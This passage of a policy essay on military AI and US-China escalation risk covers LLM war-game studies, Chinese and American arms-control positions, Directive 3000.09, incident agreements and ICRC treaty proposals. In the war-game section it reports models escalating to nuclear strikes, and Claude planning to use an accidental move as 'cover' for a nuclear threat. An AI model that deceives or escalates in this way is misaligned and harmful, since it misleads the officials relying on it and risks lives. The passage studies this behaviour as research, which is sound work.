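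Deadlines had the largest effect. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 played cautiously, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold 17 percent of the time, and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three quarters of its games. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the next, just after Gemini, its opponent, had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces.

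Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the models did not always try to correct them. Claude wrote that one of its own accidents might "provide cover" for a nuclear threat it already planned to make.

An older model seemed less willing to go to war in a simpler test. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100 in five situations that resembled cases such as Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. He varied seven facts, which gave 640 versions, and ran each one 100 times. The average answer was about 35. Strong public support at home raised it by 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23. Heavy military casualties lowered it by less than 10 points, which gives only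 modest support to the idea that war is more tempting when few soldiers would die, at least for this model. A closing window of opportunity, the consideration that weighed on Moltke, made little difference in most of the situations.

In Payne's games, by contrast, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted in every scenario about a rising and a declining power. But Payne had told the rising power in its instructions that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted those instructions when it explained its choice. The two results may differ mainly because the researchers worded the problem differently. When Chupilkin repeated his test with different models, the average answer ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a wider gap than any of his seven facts produced.

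### Why games are weak evidence about governments

Players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of a real war, and the game ends on schedule. A player who behaves sensibly throughout can feel that he has wasted everyone's time. The designer also decides what players can do and how the game can end. Payne's games kept score by territory and every one produced a winner, which may have led the models to treat conceding as losing. Real leaders have options that a game may leave out, such as stalling, asking an ally to mediate or calling the other side.

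Human players don't behave like the models. In September 1961 Thomas Schelling ran games about the Berlin crisis for American officials, and the organisers were surprised by how hard it was to get the players to start a fight. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US-China crisis. Models learn from text, and people have written far more about crises that escalated than about those in which officials decided to wait.

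The RAND game has a different weakness in that it was only one game. Its designers built the scenario to explore unintended escalation caused by autonomous systems. The game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would. It is still useful to planners because it can reveal problems they might otherwise miss.

Payne's results are better evidence about AI than about governments. If officials start asking such models for advice in a crisis, the models' behavior will matter. GPT-5.2 appeared peaceful in open-ended games but not in games with a deadline, so a ministry that tested it only in the open-ended games would have underestimated how dangerous it could be.

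### What smaller wars add

Wars between or within smaller states provide real-world evidence, which war games can't. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines whether such wars could draw in the great powers. It starts with the reassuring record of the Cold War, when the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts and none became a war between them.

The paper's three authors think this reflects good crisis management more than low risk. The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led the United States to put its nuclear forces on higher alert. In 41 percent of the 58 cases that the political scientist Paul Huth studied, the adversary escalated despite a great power's promise to defend its ally. The authors think the superpowers avoided war with each other because they had hours to decide, could talk directly and could keep some distance from their clients, all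 of which AI could weaken.

A simple calculation supports their caution. If there were 40 such conflicts and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a one in eight chance that none of them would. The Cold War record therefore makes a high risk per conflict very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a risk of 5 percent, which is still worrying.

Fighting through proxies can also keep a war small. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more serious only when it invaded openly in 2022. That invasion turned Ukraine into a testing ground for military AI. Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia processors to recognise targets in the last seconds of flight. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now trade lessons and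 parts, and armies elsewhere have moved money into autonomous systems after watching the results.

The authors are close to certain that smaller wars speed up military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed tank attacks. If AI mainly helps defenders, two rivals could both buy a lot of it and be safer. Much of the spending may also be ordinary modernisation that would have happened without the example of smaller wars. The authors conclude that the added risk of great-power war is plausible but possibly modest, which seems about right because the arms race statistics can prove so little.

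### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would differ from all these precedents. Like earlier arms races, it could end with a rival ahead or with a war. But it could also end with neither government in control, because the winner had built something it could not command. A state that hurries to keep its rival from getting ahead makes the other two outcomes more likely, because it provokes the rival and leaves less time and money for making the technology safe.

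Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that America should race to build a lead and then use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China watches the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and Washington slows down once it is ahead. Moltke's reasoning casts doubt on the first assumption, and the second is hard to reconcile with Pete Hegseth's demand for speed.

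Losing control of AI is mainly a danger with superintelligence, but simpler military AI could still help to start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. The more each government believes that AI will decide the contest, the more it stands to lose if the other gains control of the island's chip factories.

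## What Chinese officials and scholars propose

Chinese officials say that people should keep control of weapons, that no country should seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and that states should agree on rules through the United Nations. They have also offered to ban one class of autonomous weapon, but define it so narrowly that few armies would want to build one. Chinese scholars are often more specific, and several have worked on proposals with American colleagues in unofficial talks that began in 2019.

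### The ban China proposed in 2018

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons add rules through protocols, most of which cover one kind of weapon. In a paper in December 2016, China told the other members that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Its second paper, submitted in April 2018, listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon but did not repeat that support, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018).

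| Feature | What China meant by it | A weapon lacks this feature if |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough of a charge to kill | It only gathers intelligence |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes at any point in the task | A person approves even one step |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | It has a working off switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | It can tell soldiers from civilians |
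| Evolution | It teaches itself new functions that people did not expect | Its software stays fixed |

Very few weapons would have all five features. The Phalanx gun has the first two in its automatic mode, but a sailor can switch it off, it fires only at certain kinds of incoming threat, and it doesn't learn. A drone that hunted for tanks by itself would also fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back. The laws of war already forbid weapons that can't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the fourth feature alone limits the ban to weapons that no army could lawfully use. Kania notes that the Chinese military's dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly in 2011, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

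On April 13, a few days after submitting the paper, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol after all, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China onto its list of countries that favoured a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. But the delegation stressed that it wanted to ban only their use, which would leave every country free to develop and produce the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones.

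### Principles in 2021, categories in 2022

China next addressed military AI as a whole in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) describes as China's first position paper on the subject. China calls on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It wants people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time and to bear final responsibility for it. It also asks states to restrain their own research, limit the spread of military AI, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could do serious harm. It wants a universal set of international rules and objects to "overstretching the notion of national security", a complaint that would apply to American export controls.

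These principles leave states almost entirely free to build what they like. China's paper proposed no ban, numerical limits or inspections, and it accepted that countries would go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. The request to avoid premature use is close to Paul Scharre's advice about testing, and a requirement that people can always suspend a weapon would rule out some designs. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) was therefore too harsh in dismissing the document as "gibberish". But each government would decide for itself whether it had complied, and the request about absolute advantage would restrict the leading country more than the one trying to catch up.

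China returned to the five features in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. A weapon with all five features is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, allow people to suspend it at any time, and comply with the laws of war. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons.

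Many weapons fall between the two categories. Suppose enemy jamming cuts an attack drone's radio link and the drone continues to hunt for tanks. It isn't "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, but it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it can tell a tank from a bus and doesn't teach itself anything. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want such drones, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about machines like these.

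The 2022 proposal was broader than the 2018 one in one respect, because China wrote of prohibiting the weapons themselves and not only their use. But its model was again the protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids countries to use or transfer the lasers but not to make them. China argued for keeping the definition narrow because covering more technologies would cause more disagreement among the participants and make it harder to achieve anything. It also invited more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution.

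### Official statements since 2023

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is mostly about civilian AI. In it, China repeated its 2021 request that all countries, especially major ones, be prudent and responsible with AI weapons.

In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a government white paper on arms control, the country's first in 20 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. The government wrote that China was not taking part in any AI arms race and never would. In the same sentence, it said that it was making its armed forces more intelligent in line with "global military revolution trends", its own security needs and other considerations. The two claims are compatible if an arms race means abnormal growth in military spending, as it does for Scharre.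 But the United States sets many of those global trends, so following them would often mean keeping up with the United States.

In the white paper, China asks for much less on AI than on other weapons. It supports a binding protocol on biological weapons, with an effective way to verify compliance, and an internationally verifiable treaty on the material used in nuclear bombs. Its call for a framework on military AI describes a mechanism open to all countries and based on "broad consensus", but does not mention binding rules or verification.

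China took a similar line in the CCW that month. China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing lethal autonomous weapons, stressed consensus, and asked members to use the 2026 review conference to decide on the way forward. It did not repeat China's call for a ban. Any member can block a decision in the CCW, so keeping the subject there protects China, the United States and Russia from rules they dislike.

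Chinese officials spoke about human control several times in 2026. At the February summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, the diplomat Li Chijiang explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI, but neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In March a reporter asked defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon wanted American companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. He replied that humans must keep control of all relevant weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

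State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. His example was AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Chen's readers could easily have found a reason to hurry in this, whereas Shen's listeners would have heard a case for restraint.

### Fu Ying and the talks with Brookings

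Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has long argued for working with other countries on these dangers. In July 2018, at a forum at Tsinghua University in Beijing, she called for cooperation to prevent the threat from AI. In October 2019 she and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of the Brookings Institution in Washington, began a series of unofficial talks on AI and national security. In such talks, which diplomats call "Track II" dialogues, scholars and former officials can discuss ideas without committing their governments.

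Zheng writes in *China-US relations* that the first three rounds covered targets and data that should be off limits for AI weapons, how to apply international law to those weapons, and human oversight of them. In late 2020 Fu told another forum at Tsinghua that experts considered the weaponisation of AI "inevitable", and that the world therefore needed a way to govern it. She hoped for an inclusive international committee to write the rules.

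Zeng Yi, the defence executive, had also used the word "inevitable" two years earlier, when he predicted battlefields without people. Fu saw inevitability as a reason to agree on rules quickly. People who expect armies to adopt AI therefore don't always argue for a faster build-up, although Fu was not responsible for a weapons programme.

The American and Chinese teams soon found that they used the same terms to mean different things. Without agreed terms, two governments could sign a promise about "human control" and each believe that the other had broken it. The teams wrote parallel glossaries, one each. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, which seems slow.

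The participants also agreed that people should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024. At a public event two months later, Brookings (2025) linked their endorsement to the dialogue. The talks may have helped, but the United States had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022. China's public agreement was new, and outsiders can't tell how much the experts influenced it.

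### Two halves of a joint article

The dialogue's members published some of their disagreements in November 2025. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains a proposal by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, for deciding which dangers to deal with first, and responses from one American and two Chinese participants. Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: an AI system fails or a government uses one provocatively, the system acts, its action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems of its own. Nobody can estimate how likely such crises are, so Sisson suggests the two countries might instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, or start with the systems closest to entering service.

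Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, says agreements would be hard to check because software that could be useful in war sits on both civilian and military networks, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. He therefore proposes steps that neither country would regret even if the other cheated. The two militaries could announce exercises involving drone swarms and exchange documents about how they test AI, without sharing the code. They could promise never to fake each other's official messages with AI. During routine encounters, such as when one side's fighters intercept the other's aircraft, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons. They could also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

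Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks technical measures won't last without political trust and, eventually, international law. That is a common Chinese position, and it can become a reason to postpone practical steps until relations improve. But Sun is more demanding than the Americans on some points. He complains that many systems supposedly under human control give the person only "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and he wants governments to be able to show that the control is real. He also wants China and the United States to announce deployments of military AI in advance and report on operations afterwards, which would reveal much more than Kahl's notice of exercises. He sees "growing signs" of an arms race in intelligent weapons, though his government insists it isn't in one.

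By June 2026 Sun was more cautious. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of the dialogue. In his chapter, Sun advises the two countries to build on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", citing the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and would rather persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed.

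### Xiao Qian's security dilemma

In the other Chinese response to Sisson, Xiao Qian (2025), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, applies John Herz's security dilemma to AI. No authority stands above China and the United States, and no binding treaty covers the technology, so each has to guess what the other intends. China's economic and military rise alarmed Washington, which restricted Chinese access to advanced technology. Beijing saw the restrictions as an attempt to hold it back, and the mistrust made it harder to talk about safety.

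She recommends that the two governments stop describing their competition as a struggle for survival, define "red lines" for national security, work together on AI safety, and help developing countries benefit from AI. Helping developing countries would do little to calm American or Chinese fears, but it is a long-standing Chinese concern. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang also wants to examine how competition between major powers affects the security of poorer countries.

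Xiao and Sun use the term "red lines" differently. Sun means military uses of AI that every country should avoid, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, and she wants them to stop adding to the list. Sun's red lines would restrict weapons and Xiao's would mainly restrict the spread of export controls, so two negotiators could agree that they needed red lines without agreeing on what to restrict.

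Nearly all of Xiao's examples of harmful security measures are American, which weakens her account. She mentions China's military rise but not what the Chinese military is building or what it might do to Taiwan. In June 2026 she wrote that Washington needed "a shift in mindset" but asked for no similar change in Beijing. She explains well how American policy frightens China, but a Chinese government that wanted to escape the dilemma would also need to know which of its own actions frighten the United States, because it can change those.

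In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University, doubts that this is simply a security dilemma. He argues that both countries want more than to preserve their present positions, because each hopes new technology will change things in its favour. He fears that they could "win the race but lose security". If he is right, Xiao's steps would achieve less than she hopes, since a country that wants an advantage will keep looking for one even after its rival has reassured it. Xiao's account resembles the stag hunt discussed earlier, while Qi's is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

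### Human control and a hotline

In September 2026 Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published another joint article, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson focuses on AI-enabled cyberattacks against the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, and argues that only people should be able to start them. If an AI system started one by mistake, the victim might not be able to tell that nobody had ordered it.

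Jiang's list is longer. He would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and he wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson and Jiang agree on the main point, but their rules about nuclear command would still allow an AI attack that a person had ordered. These rules are weaker than Kahl's 2025 proposal that both countries promise not to use AI against those systems at all.

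Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" requires, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. For example, one government might require a person to approve each target, while the other might only require an officer to switch on a swarm and watch. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two months later left this problem unsolved, because neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

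Jiang's other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first country could explain that its action was an accident, or at least that it was investigating. But Chinese officials don't always answer such calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days.

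Qi's version of the hotline might partly avoid this problem. He would use the channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, faked or spreading, not to assign blame. The two sides would agree beforehand on a short form covering the time of the incident, the sector affected, signs of forgery and steps taken to contain it. Chinese leaders might let a duty officer send it without consulting them, though they would have to give permission before a crisis began.

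### Is China sincere?

Critics think China asks for restraint while avoiding any limits on itself. Kania suspects its ambiguity at the UN is deliberate. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", which includes using law to restrict an opponent. A campaign against autonomous weapons would put more pressure on democracies, where public opinion counts for more. China's 2018 call for a ban also carried little risk, because the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had already rejected one.

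China's exports and weapons programmes support the charge. In its 2021 paper China asked states to limit the spread of military AI, but Gregory Allen had already found Chinese companies advertising armed drones for export as capable of autonomous precision strikes. The white paper says that China sells arms only to sovereign states and requires them to certify who will use the weapons, but these rules don't limit how much a drone can do by itself. Four months after the government denied taking part in any AI arms race, China's legislature approved a plan to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent forces. Military writers had been more candid than the government. Yuan (2026) cites a 2022 article in the military's newspaper whose title describes an accelerating competition to seize the "commanding heights" of future warfare.

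Allen gives the best reply, which is that governments often lament arms races they are taking part in. If China and the United States are in a stag hunt, either could sincerely want limits and still build AI weapons as fast as it can, because it expects the other to arm. An insincere government would do the same, so the speed of China's programmes doesn't show whether China is sincere.

The narrow definition is better evidence for the critics. A treaty would bind America as well as China, so a government that mainly feared American weapons should want a ban that covered some of them. China's definition would cover hardly any. Chinese diplomats could answer that only a narrow ban had any chance in a forum that requires consensus, and even the narrow ban failed.

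China has a record of accepting inspections. According to its white paper, international inspectors had made 701 visits by the end of 2024 under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites. Like AI, chemical plants can serve both civilian and military purposes, so this record is more relevant than the trade disputes that Dodge and Hochberg cite as proof that China would cheat. But the US State Department has questioned whether China fully complies with the treaty, and Beijing probably values military AI far more than it valued chemical weapons.

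China's interests mostly match its public position on human control. Kania thinks the military is unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders prize centralised control and hesitate to give even their own officers much freedom. The Communist Party also needs armed forces that obey it. These reasons make China's promise to keep people in charge fairly believable, but they also mean China would give up little by honouring it.

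A more revealing test would be whether China accepted a rule that restricted its own military, such as Sun's proposed advance notice of deployments or a definition of human control strict enough to exclude a weapon it wanted. Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly endorsed the proposals that Sisson and Jiang published in September 2026.

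## What Western officials and scholars propose

The United States already restricts its own armed forces through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs who approves autonomous weapons but doesn't ban any. Western proposals for going further include voluntary promises, agreements on handling accidents, and a treaty that would outlaw some weapons. Most of the countries pressing hardest for a treaty have small armies, while the United States prefers the steps that would restrict it least.

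### The American rule on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department last revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, but a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Testers must also try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

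Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. If engineers later make a big enough change to the software or the intended targets, the process starts again. The Phalanx gun would not need this approval, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

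Under China's 2022 proposal, a drone that keeps hunting tanks after jamming cuts its radio link was neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". The American directive at least provides a way to decide whether to allow it. Senior officials could approve the drone if tests showed that it would stay inside a set area and stop after a set time.

When the revised Directive 3000.09 came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the Pentagon had revised it to make autonomous weapons easier to field. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that officials can waive the directive's review, that the CIA is exempt, and that as late as 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it. The U.S. Congress' *Notification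 of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the 2026 defence act, addresses part of this complaint by requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver to lawmakers within 30 days.

The directive mainly guards against the danger that worries Paul Scharre, that an army in a hurry will skip testing. In principle, it could also reassure a rival by showing that American weapons have to pass two reviews. But the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and a president can order a new version of the directive at any time.

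### The order to rewrite it

President Trump did so on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3 with no public sign of a new version.

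Trump wrote that America's competitors were using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and that previous administrations had held American forces back with bureaucracy. His description of the competitors doesn't fit China very well, since Scharre and Elsa Kania report that Chinese officers are attached to human control. If Washington loosened its rules because of a mistaken belief about China, Chinese officers who wanted looser rules could cite the American decision, and the belief would become closer to true.

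Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it orders standard testing methods and a test range. It does not ask for looser rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that Hegseth's January strategy apparently removed the requirement for human judgment, but Trump's order to update the directive suggests that the directive was still in force in June.

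In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego answered the usual objection to such rules, which is that they slow the United States down while its rivals do as they like. He argued that a hurried rewrite could lead to American weapons hitting friendly forces, and to the United States losing the use of bases in countries that didn't trust those weapons (Gallego, 2026). Either would hurt the American military even if China had no rules at all.

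Congress may limit what Hegseth can decide. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the directive's requirement for human judgment and its review process into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to intervene, and each system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it could help to choose the target. The committee's text closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it, so human control has support in both parties. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and gave more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office,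 whose budget the department wants to cut by two thirds.

Another gap concerns software that isn't itself a weapon. The directive is about weapon systems, but a program that finds targets and recommends a missile for each may shape an attack more than the missile does. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest tightening of the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already called for the Pentagon to explain which weapons needed the senior review, and the 2023 directive includes a flow chart for determining this.

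AI companies have tried to set limits too. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI instead. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. A company's refusal can therefore delay a military project, but it probably can't stop one while a competitor is willing to take the contract.

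### A declaration without China or Russia

In February 2023 the State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed it by November of that year. A year later the State Department's list had grown to 58 states, which did not include China or Russia.

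The states promise that senior officials will oversee the riskiest uses of AI, including weapons, and that lawyers will check those uses against international law. Armed forces are supposed to give each system a well-defined job, test it throughout its service life, and teach its users not to trust it too readily. They should also be able to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. Most of this resembles existing American policy, so Washington had to change little to endorse it. The February version also included a call for states to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text did not.

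The declaration could make accidents less likely among countries that often fight alongside each other. It does much less to reduce fear between rivals, because the main rivals haven't joined, the promises aren't binding and nobody checks whether states keep them. Jin, a Chinese analyst whose views Geopolitechs summarises, objects to later norms of the same kind, arguing that "responsible use" is vague and that the rules would protect the lead of countries that developed the technology early. An American official could answer that testing a weapon properly doesn't stop other countries from catching up.

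That answer has become harder to give because the United States now declines some promises of this sort itself. It stayed out of the February 2026 declaration at A Coruña, which about a third of the countries attending signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Several delegates said uncertainty about relations between America and Europe had made other governments hesitate. Dawn describes the governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". A voluntary promise would be nearly useless if they were in one, rather than in a stag hunt.

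### Making accidents less dangerous

Under confidence-building measures, rivals talk and share some information but don't give up any weapons. Lonergan points out that the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has no means of enforcement. It also won't slow either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, she says, and she thinks it is better judged as a way to prevent accidental escalation. The two governments share a particular worry about AI and nuclear weapons. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's security, so the two sides may come to the talks with different priorities.

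The main precedents come from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. In Helsinki in 1975, countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain agreed to give notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and allowed inspections. These small commitments became more demanding, but that took eleven years, and military exercises are much easier to observe than software. Lonergan also cautions that both the rivalry and the technology are different today.

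Several scholars have adapted the idea to AI. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania argued in a 2019 paper for CSET that great powers could cooperate on the safety and security of AI while continuing to compete. Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made a similar case in 2020, reasoning that no government wants a war it didn't choose. Their suggestions included an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet naval accord. Horowitz and Scharre developed this proposal in 2021, adding that states could mark their autonomous vehicles and keep them out of certain areas.

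By 1972, American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing, harassing and occasionally hitting each other. Under the accord they signed that year, captains had to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and avoid simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. The navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss complaints, but neither had to give up any ships. Incidents still happened, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but both navies kept the agreement because neither gained anything from accidents.

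### Two drones collide

Suppose two uncrewed, self-steering boats, one American and one Chinese, collide at night near a disputed reef in the South China Sea, and the Chinese boat sinks. The American boat had swerved to avoid a fishing vessel. The American officers can see this in its log, but the Chinese officers have no crew to question and know only that an American boat turned towards theirs before they lost contact.

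Without an agreement, the Americans try to call, but no Chinese officer has permission to answer. The Americans hesitate to send the log because it would reveal how the boat navigates. The Chinese command can't rule out an attack, so it sets its other boats to treat any close approach as hostile. The next morning a second American boat arrives to recover debris, and a Chinese boat fires on it. Each government now has evidence that the other is aggressive, although neither decided to start a fight.

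With an agreement, both boats broadcast a signal that identifies them as uncrewed, and both follow the same rules on distance and right of way. That makes the collision less likely, though the fishing vessel could still cause one. If the boats still collide, the American duty officer sends the time, position and course through a channel that his Chinese counterpart already has permission to use. Both navies pull their other boats back to an agreed distance, and experts later compare selected parts of the logs. The Chinese command might still suspect a lie. But it could see that the Americans had pulled back, which an attacker would be less likely to do, and it would have some time to investigate before its own machines had to react.

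The record of real incidents is mixed. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later, after American protests. The two countries settled the matter without a special agreement on drones. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The two militaries had signed an agreement on maritime safety talks three years earlier, but it had not given them a reliable way to deal with a crisis. The case suggests that a signed agreement is not enough, and that a collision without deaths may be easier to settle.

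Chinese officials have reportedly compared rules of this kind to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They think such rules would make it safer for American forces to patrol near China, when China wants them to stay away. A navy that knows a rival's boat will always turn away at 500 metres could also exploit that rule, using its own boats to herd the rival's out of disputed waters. The best reply to both objections is that navies already face these problems with crewed ships, which follow known rules for avoiding collisions. Rivals sometimes exploit those rules, but navies still prefer them to having none.

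An agreement of this sort addresses the false alarms and misread signals that Thomas Schelling analysed. It would do little to restrain a government that wants more AI weapons than its rival, or to ease the fear of falling behind. The Senate committee wants records of targeting decisions and near misses, which would make the agreement easier to operate because American officers would have better evidence to show their Chinese counterparts.

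### What a treaty would forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for binding limits on autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. States could keep the rest, but with restrictions on their targets, how long and over how large an area they operate, and their use where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

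The table applies these proposals to four weapons.

| Weapon | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on a warship | Restricted | It fires at missiles close to the ship, and sailors can switch it off |
| Drone that selects and attacks soldiers by itself | Banned | It targets people |
| Weapon that keeps changing its own behaviour in the field | Banned if its users can't predict the results | Nobody could judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful |
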